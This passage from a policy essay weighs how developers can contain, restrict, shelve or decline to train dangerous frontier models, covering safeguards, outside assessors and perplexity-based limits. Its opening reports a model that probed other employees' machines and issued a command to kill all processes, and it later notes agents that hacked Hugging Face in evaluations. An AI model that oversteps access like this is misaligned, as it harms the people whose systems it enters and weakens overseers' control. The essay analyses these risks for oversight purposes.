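That judgement is generous. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other running machines without good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end. The low severity was partly luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

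OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July, a day before Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Those agents were running in evaluations, so the two reports don't conflict, but a good record in one part of a company doesn't show that its other work is safe.

The episode also provides the best argument for internal use. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and real tasks exposed failures that its tests had missed. But this argument only supports using a model slowly enough to learn from each failure. Suppose a model tries to get around a limit in one session in 2,000. If 20 employees each start five sessions a day, engineers can expect one attempt every 20 days and have time to study it. If 2,000 employees do the same, engineers can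 expect about five attempts a day.

### Are the safeguards switched on?

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned in September that internal models often run without important safeguards. Chan told journalists that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents but did not name any.

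Both companies have acknowledged that safeguards were off in the evaluations that led to their summer incidents. But those evaluations tested hacking ability, so the admissions don't show that employees ordinarily use internal models without safeguards.

Chan also argued that the evaluations companies publish may not represent how they use their models. OpenAI's experience with the long-running model supports him, since the company's evaluations did not cover the failures it saw in use.

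Chan said the public can't completely trust developers to report on their own models, and outside assessors are a partial answer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest RL run. That week, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation in a lawsuit, but outside assessors with access to the records could help establish how serious the other incidents were.

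### Four choices

A developer that considers a model too dangerous to release can study it in containment, let staff use it under limits, or shelve it. If the developer sees the danger early enough, it can decide not to train the model.

| Choice | What the developer gains | Main remaining risks |
|---|---|---|
| Contain it for study | Evidence about its abilities and behaviour | Escape or theft |
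| Use it internally under limits | Useful work, and evidence from real tasks | Abuse of the access it needs for that work; faster development of a stronger model |
| Shelve it, with the weights locked away and nobody running it | Time to solve the problems | Theft, or a hasty decision to bring it back |
| Do not train it | No new model to escape or steal | Less warning of what rivals' models will do |

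A decision not to release a model doesn't by itself stop employees from using it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised concerns about the model's conduct. According to Exame, the company later said it had delayed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria. To shelve the model fully, OpenAI would also have to end internal access and lock up every checkpoint.

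Shelving one version also doesn't stop a developer from releasing the next. News of the GPT-6.1 decision came out on 28 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. This was reasonable if the newer model behaves better, because the objection to GPT-6.1 was more about how it behaved than how capable it was. But the delay did little to limit how capable OpenAI's public models became.

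Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model weights. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work that advances its models to projects such as alignment. The delay makes sense because a developer should be able to protect a model's weights before it creates them.

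Containment for study is the best starting point for a model that already exists. The developer can then open the model to internal use by granting one kind of access at a time, and withdraw any access that the model misuses. The developer should shelve the model if serious failures continue after repairs, or if the monitors can no longer follow what the model is doing.

The developer should also distinguish between kinds of internal work. It could, for example, let a model repair billing software but not do research on pretraining. A model that helps design its successor could create a more dangerous system before anyone has learned to control the present one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the company's most recent models.

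### Pachocki's common limit

A company that decides not to train a model may fall behind one that does. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November, therefore proposed limits that all frontier developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. One possible condition for going further is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* later endorsed shared thresholds and said the criteria for passing the first one should focus on how well people can monitor the models.

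Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each position in a text that the model didn't train on, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50, 25 and 50 per cent, its log-perplexity is about 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5. Its average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among about two and a half equally likely tokens.

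OpenAI published approximate log-perplexities. The other two columns follow from them if the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

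The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared as the score has fallen. He doesn't know which abilities would come next.

An advantage of perplexity for containment is that a developer can measure it early and safely. A model needs no tools to predict text, so it can't attack anything during the measurement. If the score suggests that the model may be dangerous, the developer could prepare a stronger environment before giving the model a command line.

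But perplexity reflects only some of the ways developers improve models. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. It could also miss the persistence and rule-breaking that reinforcement learning can encourage.

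The scores are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measured its models on its internal codebase, which its rivals don't have. Companies divide text into tokens differently, too. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.8, and another splits it into 80 with a log-perplexity of 1.0. Multiplying each score by the number of tokens gives 80 for both, so they predicted the passage equally well, but the first appears better. Dividing that total by the number of characters would fix this, though developers would still need to agree on a shared text and keep it out of their training data.

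PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. OpenAI sensibly wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but the proposal doesn't yet require anyone to stop.

### How much time does containment buy?

A developer's restraint matters less once somebody else has an equally capable model. Models with public weights are the hardest case because nobody can contain them. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that the leading ones are four to seven months behind closed models. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, so if that gap holds, a model with public weights will match it between January and April 2027.

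The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and the gap may be different in mathematics or biology. It also counts from a closed model's release, so if a company had kept its model internal for three months first, the total lead would be seven to ten months. Rivals with closed models may catch up sooner, as OpenAI did when it matched Mythos Preview on one of the institute's tests.

Containment can be worthwhile even if it delays the danger by only a few months. It prevents accidents during those months, whatever rivals do, and defenders can use the time to repair software. In April, Axios quoted Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing frontier risks, as saying that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software.

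After a model finds flaws, the software's maintainers still have to repair them. Suppose it finds 20,000 serious flaws and the maintainers can repair 100 a day. They would need 200 days to repair them all, but in four months they could repair about 12,000, starting with the worst. Users then have to install the repairs, which they can't do until the maintainers release a new version. In Brotli's case, the release took months.

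Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) points out that models with public weights can help defenders too. According to an earlier Fortune story that Gioino links to, Hugging Face turned to Chinese open-source AI during the July attack after the guardrails on American models hindered its defence.

The value of a few months therefore depends on what the developer does with its model. If the developer shelves the model, nobody can use it to find flaws. If the developer never trains it, defenders get no early help from it, although the developer's staff could work on security instead. A contained model can examine copies of widely used software without internet access, and staff can send its findings to the maintainers. Staff should verify each flaw before reporting it, because thousands of false reports would slow repairs.
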